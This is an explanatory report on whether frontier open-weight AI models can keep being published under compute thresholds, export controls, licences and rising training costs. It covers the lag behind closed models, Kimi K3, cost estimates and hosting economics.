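# Whether frontier open-source AI can survive compute thresholds, classification regimes, export controls and training costs

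## What is frontier open-source AI, and what would it mean for it to survive?

Frontier open-source AI commonly refers to AI models that are among the most capable of their time and that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download contains 2.8 trillion numbers and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The best-known models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, which means that users send text to a service run by the developer or a partner and receive an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. Whether companies can keep publishing models as capable as Kimi K3 is uncertain, for legal and financial reasons.

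### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of connected layers of simple calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. During training, a program feeds the network some text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, chemistry and Python. Engineers don't write this knowledge into the weights, and nobody can simply read it from them.

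Few developers have documented the training process as fully as the K2 Team (2026) in *K2-Horizon*, which covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, or weights. In pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the computing power, it processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A shorter stage on more carefully chosen text followed. In post-training, the team trained separate copies of the model on five kinds of work, such as search and the use of software tools. Each copy attempted tasks, a program scored the results, and training adjusted the weights to favour whatever had worked. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it one last time on worked examples.

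The usual measure of all this effort is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token for every parameter in use. The words "in use" matter, because many recent models route each token through a small part of the network. The largest K2-Horizon model has only about 24 billion active parameters, meaning the ones that work on any given token, so its pre-training comes to roughly

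6 × (23.6 × 10⁹ active parameters) × (15.1 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The remaining 355 billion parameters add little to that sum but still have to fit in memory, so a model can be cheap to train for its size and still be hard to host.

Running a finished model uses the same kind of arithmetic as training, but with the weights held fixed, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning means resuming training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as legal drafts or text in a language that the original developer neglected. It requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to do it for the customer. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, credits distillation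 with making some fine-tuning far cheaper. Because the student needs only the teacher's answers, distillation can work on closed models too.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition of "open source" software, which has been fairly settled for decades. Its definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. In addition to the weights, a developer must release the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

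That last requirement does not cover the data itself. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible", arguing that training data is the source code of a neural network and that the definition lets developers keep it secret. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, treats the comparison with source code as a misunderstanding. It argues that people who modify a trained model do not usually need the original data, and that some data, such as medical records, cannot legally be shared. A stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the few models that developers can train entirely on shareable text.

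This dispute hardly matters at the frontier, because most developers there do not meet even the laxer standard. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how a model was pre-trained. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criteria for training code or for data that others could replicate. They met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for the 14 releases classed as open source. Part of that gap arises because releases were grouped by whether their code and data were available. Changes within model families are better evidence. Of 24 new versions, 11 scored lower than their predecessors and six scored higher. The score for DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, fell from 6 to 3.

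Licences are the other obstacle. Under Moonshot AI's terms for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. The requirement of a separate agreement is enough to remove the freedom to use a system without asking. Willison points out that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" in its own materials, but the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* uses the wrong term in its headline. Meta's Llama models also fall short, because their licences are restrictive and they come without training code. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for nearly all of the models that journalists and politicians call open source.

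*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions competitive advantage and privacy as reasons developers hold things back. The law on resharing text is also uncertain, so a company may feel safe training on a collection of web pages but much less safe releasing it publicly.

Michael Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, that the missing material does not matter to most users, because the weights alone offer low cost, local control and customisation. He is surely right about a start-up that wants to run a model cheaply, but a laboratory that hopes to build the model's successor needs more. With only the weights, it can fine-tune the model but cannot rerun the pre-training on better text or with a changed design, so it must wait for the original developer to release the next generation. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam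 and colleagues (2026) therefore set a stricter standard in *Project Greenhouse*, counting a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if outsiders can derive its weights using public sources and public steps at every stage.

K2-Horizon is the notable exception among large recent models. The K2 Team released 380 intermediate snapshots of the weights, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. In the team's own tests against four open-weight models of about the same date, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most benchmarks of coding and multi-step computer work, though it trailed on expert-level science. A fully open model can therefore perform close to the best open models, though few models at that level are fully open.

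### What a developer gives up by publishing

Access to an AI model can range from internal use only to full release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. At any level of access below that, the developer keeps control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut people off, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy.

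Suppose a company learns after launch that its model is much better at writing malicious software than tests had suggested. If the model is closed, the company can add a filter the same day, close the accounts of people misusing it, or switch the model off. If the company has published the weights, it can release a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take down the old one. A takedown deters casual users, according to Bengio and colleagues, but determined ones will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The corrected version helps only where people choose to install it. The company also can't rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune those refusals away, probably without the company ever finding out.

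A licence can forbid all this, but users may ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence explicitly prohibited military use.

Size gives the largest open models some protection against misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop, but seven companies were renting it out at the time of Willison's note, within about a day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. These hosts can monitor and refuse customers much as the developer of a closed model does, but Moonshot cannot do this for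 them. The model could remain available through such hosts if Moonshot went out of business.

A company can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can never take them back. No law or shortage can now make Kimi K3 disappear. But it can't stay at the frontier, because better models keep arriving, so open-weight AI will last at the frontier only as long as somebody keeps publishing new weights.

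### Four pressures, and where each one acts

Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Under a classification regime, a government singles out models for what they can do, as the United States does for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409, or restricts who may receive their weights. Export controls, chiefly American, limit who can obtain the advanced chips that training requires. The fourth pressure is the cost of training, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch. A company that gives its weights away has to recover that money some other way.

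Compute thresholds and training costs affect the developer before a model is released. Export controls on chips limit what suppliers can sell to the developer, and they can also affect people who want to run a very large model that someone else has published. Only classification can apply to the published file itself, by determining whether a company may post it and who may host or use it. But it binds only the people and companies that obey, and it doesn't remove copies already in circulation.

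Rules of any of these kinds can also fit open models badly, however strict or lenient they are. Tse and colleagues observe that many standard methods of managing AI risk assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. A developer of open weights cannot meet requirements to do these things, so it has to do the equivalent work before publication or not publish.

### Three senses of survival

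People who ask whether open-source AI will survive tend to have different things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

The least demanding form of survival is continued publication, meaning that someone keeps releasing the weights of models near the frontier. Such models have lately lagged the frontier by less than a year. Kimi K3 scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). One or two rich companies would be enough to keep publication going, but relying on so few makes it precarious, because it could end if they changed strategy.

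Independent production is a stricter test of survival. It requires that small companies, universities and non-profit groups be able to make frontier open models themselves, rather than only adapt those that large companies release. Rising costs could make this impossible even if Moonshot and DeepSeek kept releasing weights. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as success. Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo trained a competitive model for ranking search results from scratch, running most of their experiments on a handful of chips, but they say it would be unreasonable for them to compete with the frontier laboratories across the board.

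Survival can also mean lawful use, the freedom of ordinary people and organisations to download, run, modify and build on weights without breaking the law or a contract. This freedom can vary by country. It can also vary by firm, as Kimi K3's licence already shows on a small scale. Frank fears a licensing regime that would in effect close all models, or an outright ban above some level of capability. Banned weights would still circulate among people willing to break the law, but a hospital or a bank could no longer build on them.

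## How close are open models to the frontier, and who makes them?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, though the lag appears longer on tests with secret questions. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of ability and an open model matching it. The result can change by months depending on which tests researchers include and how close a score must be to count as a match.

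### How researchers measure the lag

The most careful general estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months.

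The average lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly." Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it trailed in the rest. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But the error range on Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes Gemini's score, so the generous rule may well treat the two as equal.

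Epoch also found that open models trailed the frontier by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months therefore seems a fairer reading of Epoch's data than the four months in its headline.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a GitHub user's analysis from June 2026, compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Intelligence Index. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and is built from benchmarks that are hard for current models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

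Governments have concentrated on hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of, say, a data analyst with little security knowledge, and eight required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

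AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where each had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had never been at the frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it used only a few networks, and because a model that stalls may be bad at long plans rather than hacking. The two kinds of test together produced the estimate of four to seven months.

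Two other assessments produced similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an Epoch index of hacking ability to the newer GLM-5.3 in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it four months behind. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind in general.

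### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. These figures are rough because the analysis had only about 110 results across the 17 benchmarks. But Epoch's researchers also report that open models do worse on private tests, and they suspect that open developers tune their models harder to the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on Epoch's benchmark of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a task that presumably few developers tune for.

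Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any fixed set of benchmarks misleads, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old benchmark can no longer separate models once most of them score near the top. Older models can also score too low on a new, hard benchmark to be ranked reliably, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of 2023 models on the current index is partly noise for this reason.

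Open models may be more competitive as products now than when they came closest to closed models on benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best closed models on tests, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. As evidence of demand, they cite Fireworks, a model-hosting company that processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March.

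Price is part of the reason. AISI gave every model the same token limit, but a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A buyer with a fixed budget could give the open models many more attempts than AISI did.

Finally, outsiders can test only the closed models they can access. Epoch's researchers note that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, which makes the true gap larger than the measured one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable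 open-weight model at hacking. No comparable test exists for models that companies use only internally.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap has grown slightly on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch found an average lag of three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four months and 8 points in early 2026. The change is too small, and the second period too short, to be much of a trend.

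On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag shrank from the summer of 2024 until at least June 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Doubleword, 2026), a company blog post, fitted a straight line to the data and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date, but it didn't. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a separate comparison published on 3 December, put the best open model 93 days behind, little better than the 3.4 months of June.

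Open models gained most clearly in hacking. AISI estimated that they trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned in July that open models might not reproduce the large jump that closed ones had made in the spring, but they did so within months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) found that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

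Other measures suggest that open models were once closer to the frontier than they are now. The comparison of public and private benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The investor Tunguz says that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, closed models had a huge lead in 2023, open models nearly matched them for most of a year after R1, and closed models have since pulled ahead again.

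The evidence best fits a lag that has been fairly stable through 2026. Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) and has risen by 14 points a year since, so open developers must now improve their models more than twice as fast to stay the same number of months behind.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, and its design keeps it affordable to use despite its size. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts. The model selects 16 of them for each token, and two additional shared experts always run. As a result, only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's official description of the model, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot also trained the model to work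 with weights stored in about four bits each instead of the common 16, which cuts the download to little more than a quarter of the size. The model accepts text and images, and can take in about a million tokens at once.

Moonshot published the weights, a code repository and a technical report, but not the training data. Customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 16 July, while the weights came out on 27 July. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did safety work. Measuring the lag from a model's first appearance therefore understates it by a few weeks for anyone who needs to download the weights.

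Many reports said that K3 came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. ChatSlide (2026), a software company, checked the licence file in August and found that this was wrong. The mistake probably arose because the previous generation, Kimi K2, did use a modified MIT licence. Moonshot's only change to that licence, quoted by Willison, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. K3's custom licence keeps a similar rule and adds a more serious one, which requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million revenue limit for this rule "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. In practice, Moonshot can decide which large companies sell access to K3, though anyone may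 still run it for themselves.

Most of the scores in Moonshot's description come from its own tests, but some come from outside organisations. The table shows five of these. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and the other figures are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1510 |
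| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| APEX-Agents (multi-step office work) | 41.0 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 35.6 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 49.7 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 31.3 |

K3 trails Fable 5 on all five tests, beats GPT-5.6 Sol on three, and is well ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. Its deficit on GDPval-AA is modest. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 61-point lead means that judges would prefer its work about 59% of the time. Moonshot chose which tests to list, but they include some on which K3 is clearly weak, such as the physics benchmark CritPt, where it scores 23.4% against 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

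Some of K3's wins may be overstated. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot itself says may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3 looks weaker on hacking than on office work. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It beat GLM-5.2 but finished far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages, The Decoder reported.

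Moonshot improved on K3 within three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the company did not have to repeat the expensive first stage of training. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company said it had cut hacking material from the training data, but AISI's December result suggests that the model kept plenty of hacking skill. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

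### Who publishes the leading open models

Late in 2026 the main developers of open-weight models were:

- **China:** Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Z.ai (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen 3.8).
- **United States:** Amazon (Ergo), OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b), Google (Gemma 4), Meta (Muse Glimmer) and the start-up Thinking Machines.
- **France:** Mistral AI (the Mistral and Mixtral models).
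- **United Arab Emirates:** the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (K2-Horizon).

Near the frontier, the supply is less varied than the list suggests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names four models as examples of the most capable, one from each of the Chinese companies. Several of the American models are much smaller or older. The largest version of Gemma 4 in Epoch's data has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as K3, and Muse Glimmer can run on a personal device. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025 and scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Kimi K2.6, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's current pace.

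American companies can build such models, but they keep their best ones closed. By a count that Hedlin cites, the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and China produced 35. Meta used to be the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama series, but it offered its stronger 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a hosted service. Alibaba has also kept some of its larger models closed, including Qwen3-Max. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek most consistently publish their best models, and all three are under the authority of the Chinese government.

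Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how far behind open models would be without the Chinese companies. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier in December, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without any Chinese models, the best open model would therefore have been at most about six months behind instead of three. Users could tolerate that for a while, but after that the gap would depend on whether Amazon, or some other company outside China, kept releasing models as good as Ergo.

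## What does a frontier model cost, and who would pay to give one away?

The most expensive training runs of 2026 cost several hundred million dollars each, and the research behind them costs several times more. A company that publishes the model lets its competitors sell it too. Companies that do so mostly hope to earn the money back in other ways, such as renting out computers or taking a share of what other companies earn by hosting it. Some publish only models they have already replaced with better ones.

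### What the money pays for

The most detailed public estimate stops at the end of 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, studied 41 models that ranked among the ten largest of their time by training compute. A training run doesn't use up its chips, so they charged each run only for the value that its hardware lost along the way. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out, which gives

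cost of hardware ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32.

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run begins. A chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, therefore costs about $1.10 an hour, plus electricity. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. Those estimates were about twice as high, presumably because rent also covers a cloud company's other costs and profit.

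OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive model by the first method, at $40 million. The hardware that trained it cost about $800 million to buy. A developer that can't rent enough chips needs the larger sum before it can start training.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-4 and three other models, including experiments and staff pay. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. They did not list data separately, though developers buy some of it and pay people to write or grade examples. Some data costs appear as computing because developers use existing models to generate training text. One company's open release can lower another's costs in this way. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its own model, Inkling, according to Fortune (2026).

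The quoted cost of a model is usually that of the final training run, which produces the released weights. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this run is a small part of the total. They compared two Chinese developers' spending on research computing, taken from stock-market filings, with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models each company released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. At OpenAI in 2024, they accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

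Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final training run. The newer figures imply 4 to 10 times. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the newer figures measure spending rather than computing and include each company's general research, but the older range now looks low.

### The $5.6 million model

The best-known price in AI is the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. After R1 came out, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock-market history, as Stanford HAI recounts. The sum behind the price is short:

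2.79 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour ≈ $5.6 million.

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and the $2 is an assumed rental price for that hour. The total covers only V3's final training run. It leaves out staff, data, buying the chips, the experiments that led to the design, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

For what it covers, the figure is believable. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with the formula

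cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

They assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that an hour of chip time costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions and the same type of chip, the 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training for the largest K2-Horizon model would cost between $2.5 million and $12 million. Epoch estimates that R1 took about twice as much computation, so a few million dollars for V3's final run is plausible.

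The whole project cost far more than V3's final run. If that run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on computing, not counting staff. This estimate is rough because the shares come from a full year of each company's work and vary a good deal.

A still lower figure, $4.6 million, circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) attributes it to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 2.3 million GPU-hours. This is plausible for one final run, but the source gave no GPU-hour count to check it against, and the figure may not include pre-training the underlying Kimi K2 model. It certainly doesn't represent everything Moonshot spent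 to become able to make such a model.

Both figures are also too low for the open models of 2026. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters to V3's 37 billion, so each training token takes 2.8 times as much computation. With the same amount of text and the same cost per FLOP, its pre-training would cost about $16 million. Moonshot probably used more text, and also had to pay for post-training. Tens of millions of dollars seems a reasonable guess for the final run, which is still well below the cost of the most expensive closed models.

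### What a fixed budget buys

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that it grows 3.5-fold a year. That agrees with its estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4.

Estimates for individual models have risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch's database. By July 2026 the record had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record was about $400 million, having doubled about every year. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have brought it to about $2.6 billion.

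Part of the difference may come from missing data, since Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models and developers of closed models publish few details. Growth has also been uneven. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously raised compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. Cottier and colleagues expected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, but known estimates are still below that.

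At any of these rates, a developer whose budget doesn't grow falls behind quickly. The table shows how much of a later frontier run a developer could fund with the money that pays for one full run today.

| Yearly growth in frontier cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (record runs since GPT-4) | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.4-fold (Cottier and colleagues) | 42% | 17% | 7% |
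| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI) | 29% | 8% | 2% |

At Epoch's rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of a frontier run grows about twelvefold in two years, so a developer whose budget once covered a run can pay for only about a twelfth of one. Better chips let the developer buy about 2.2 times as much computation with the same money, but a frontier run now uses 25 times as much.

### Why catching up costs less

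The cost of matching any particular model falls over time, which helps explain how developers with much less money stay only months behind. Cheaper computing alone would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $45 million after two years. Better training methods save more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a guess of ten times as much for OpenAI's o1, an earlier model that R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks.

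The same essay considers whether such savings could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. It says poorer companies are unlikely to out-invent richer ones, which can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Copying ideas helps, but richer companies can copy too, most easily from competitors that publish their work. Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

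Distillation is a cheap way to get a good mathematics model, but a small model doesn't gain all the abilities of the larger one it learns from. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Distillation also depends on access to the larger model, and a leading company can restrict that access.

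A follower still has to keep raising its budget. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to the same essay. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May, according to Fortune, would have covered less than three weeks of compute at that rate, but it could pay for many training runs the size of K3's if the guess of tens of millions of dollars is right. Companies like Moonshot don't have the money to lead, but they can probably afford to follow for some time.

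The price of using a model is a poor guide to what it cost to train. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. These prices have to cover the cost of running the model, plus whatever margin the seller can get. Low prices help users but leave the developer less to spend on its next model.

### What it takes to run a very large open model

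K3's weights have to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, says the official minimum for running K3 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 of the smaller B200s. AMD calculated that K3 would fill about 71% of the memory on eight of its MI355X chips, before counting some of the working space the software needs. Moonshot recommends far more, at least 64 AI chips.

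The extra chips lower the cost of each answer. To generate text, chips must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A host therefore processes many customers' tokens together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. K3 makes this harder because it sends each token to only 16 of its 896 experts. A host must process 56 tokens at once for each expert to receive even one on average, and thousands for each reading of an expert's weights to serve many tokens. The text of all those conversations also takes up memory.

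Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which are not on the official list, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. At the same price per chip, a cluster of 64 would cost $1.1 million a year, and newer chips cost more. For $64, a customer could instead buy 4.3 million output tokens from Moonshot. Renting the chips would therefore save money only for an organisation that continuously generated more than about 1,200 output tokens a second, ignoring Moonshot's separate charge for input. A bank or a hospital may still prefer its own machines for confidentiality, but a hosted service will be cheaper for most users.

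Somewhat smaller models are much easier to run at home. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two such desktops could be enough for one programmer or a small office, though not for thousands of customers.

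### Why companies publish weights

Publishing a model's weights passes much of the cost of serving it to other companies. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese developers turned to open weights because they were short of hardware, not as part of a grand strategy. Foreign cloud companies could run the models at their own expense, while researchers around the world helped improve them. This explains well how a company with few chips can win users abroad, but not how it pays for its next model, because the foreign hosts collect the customers' money.

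Moonshot's answer is to require large hosts of K3 to sign a separate agreement, and Interconnected reports that American companies have been signing. Meta has a similar rule for Muse Spark Open, covering companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says that developers use such rules to get a share of the revenue from reselling their models. Such a licence makes the model less open, but it gives the developer a reason to keep publishing, because the developer can charge the few large hosts while everyone else uses the model free.

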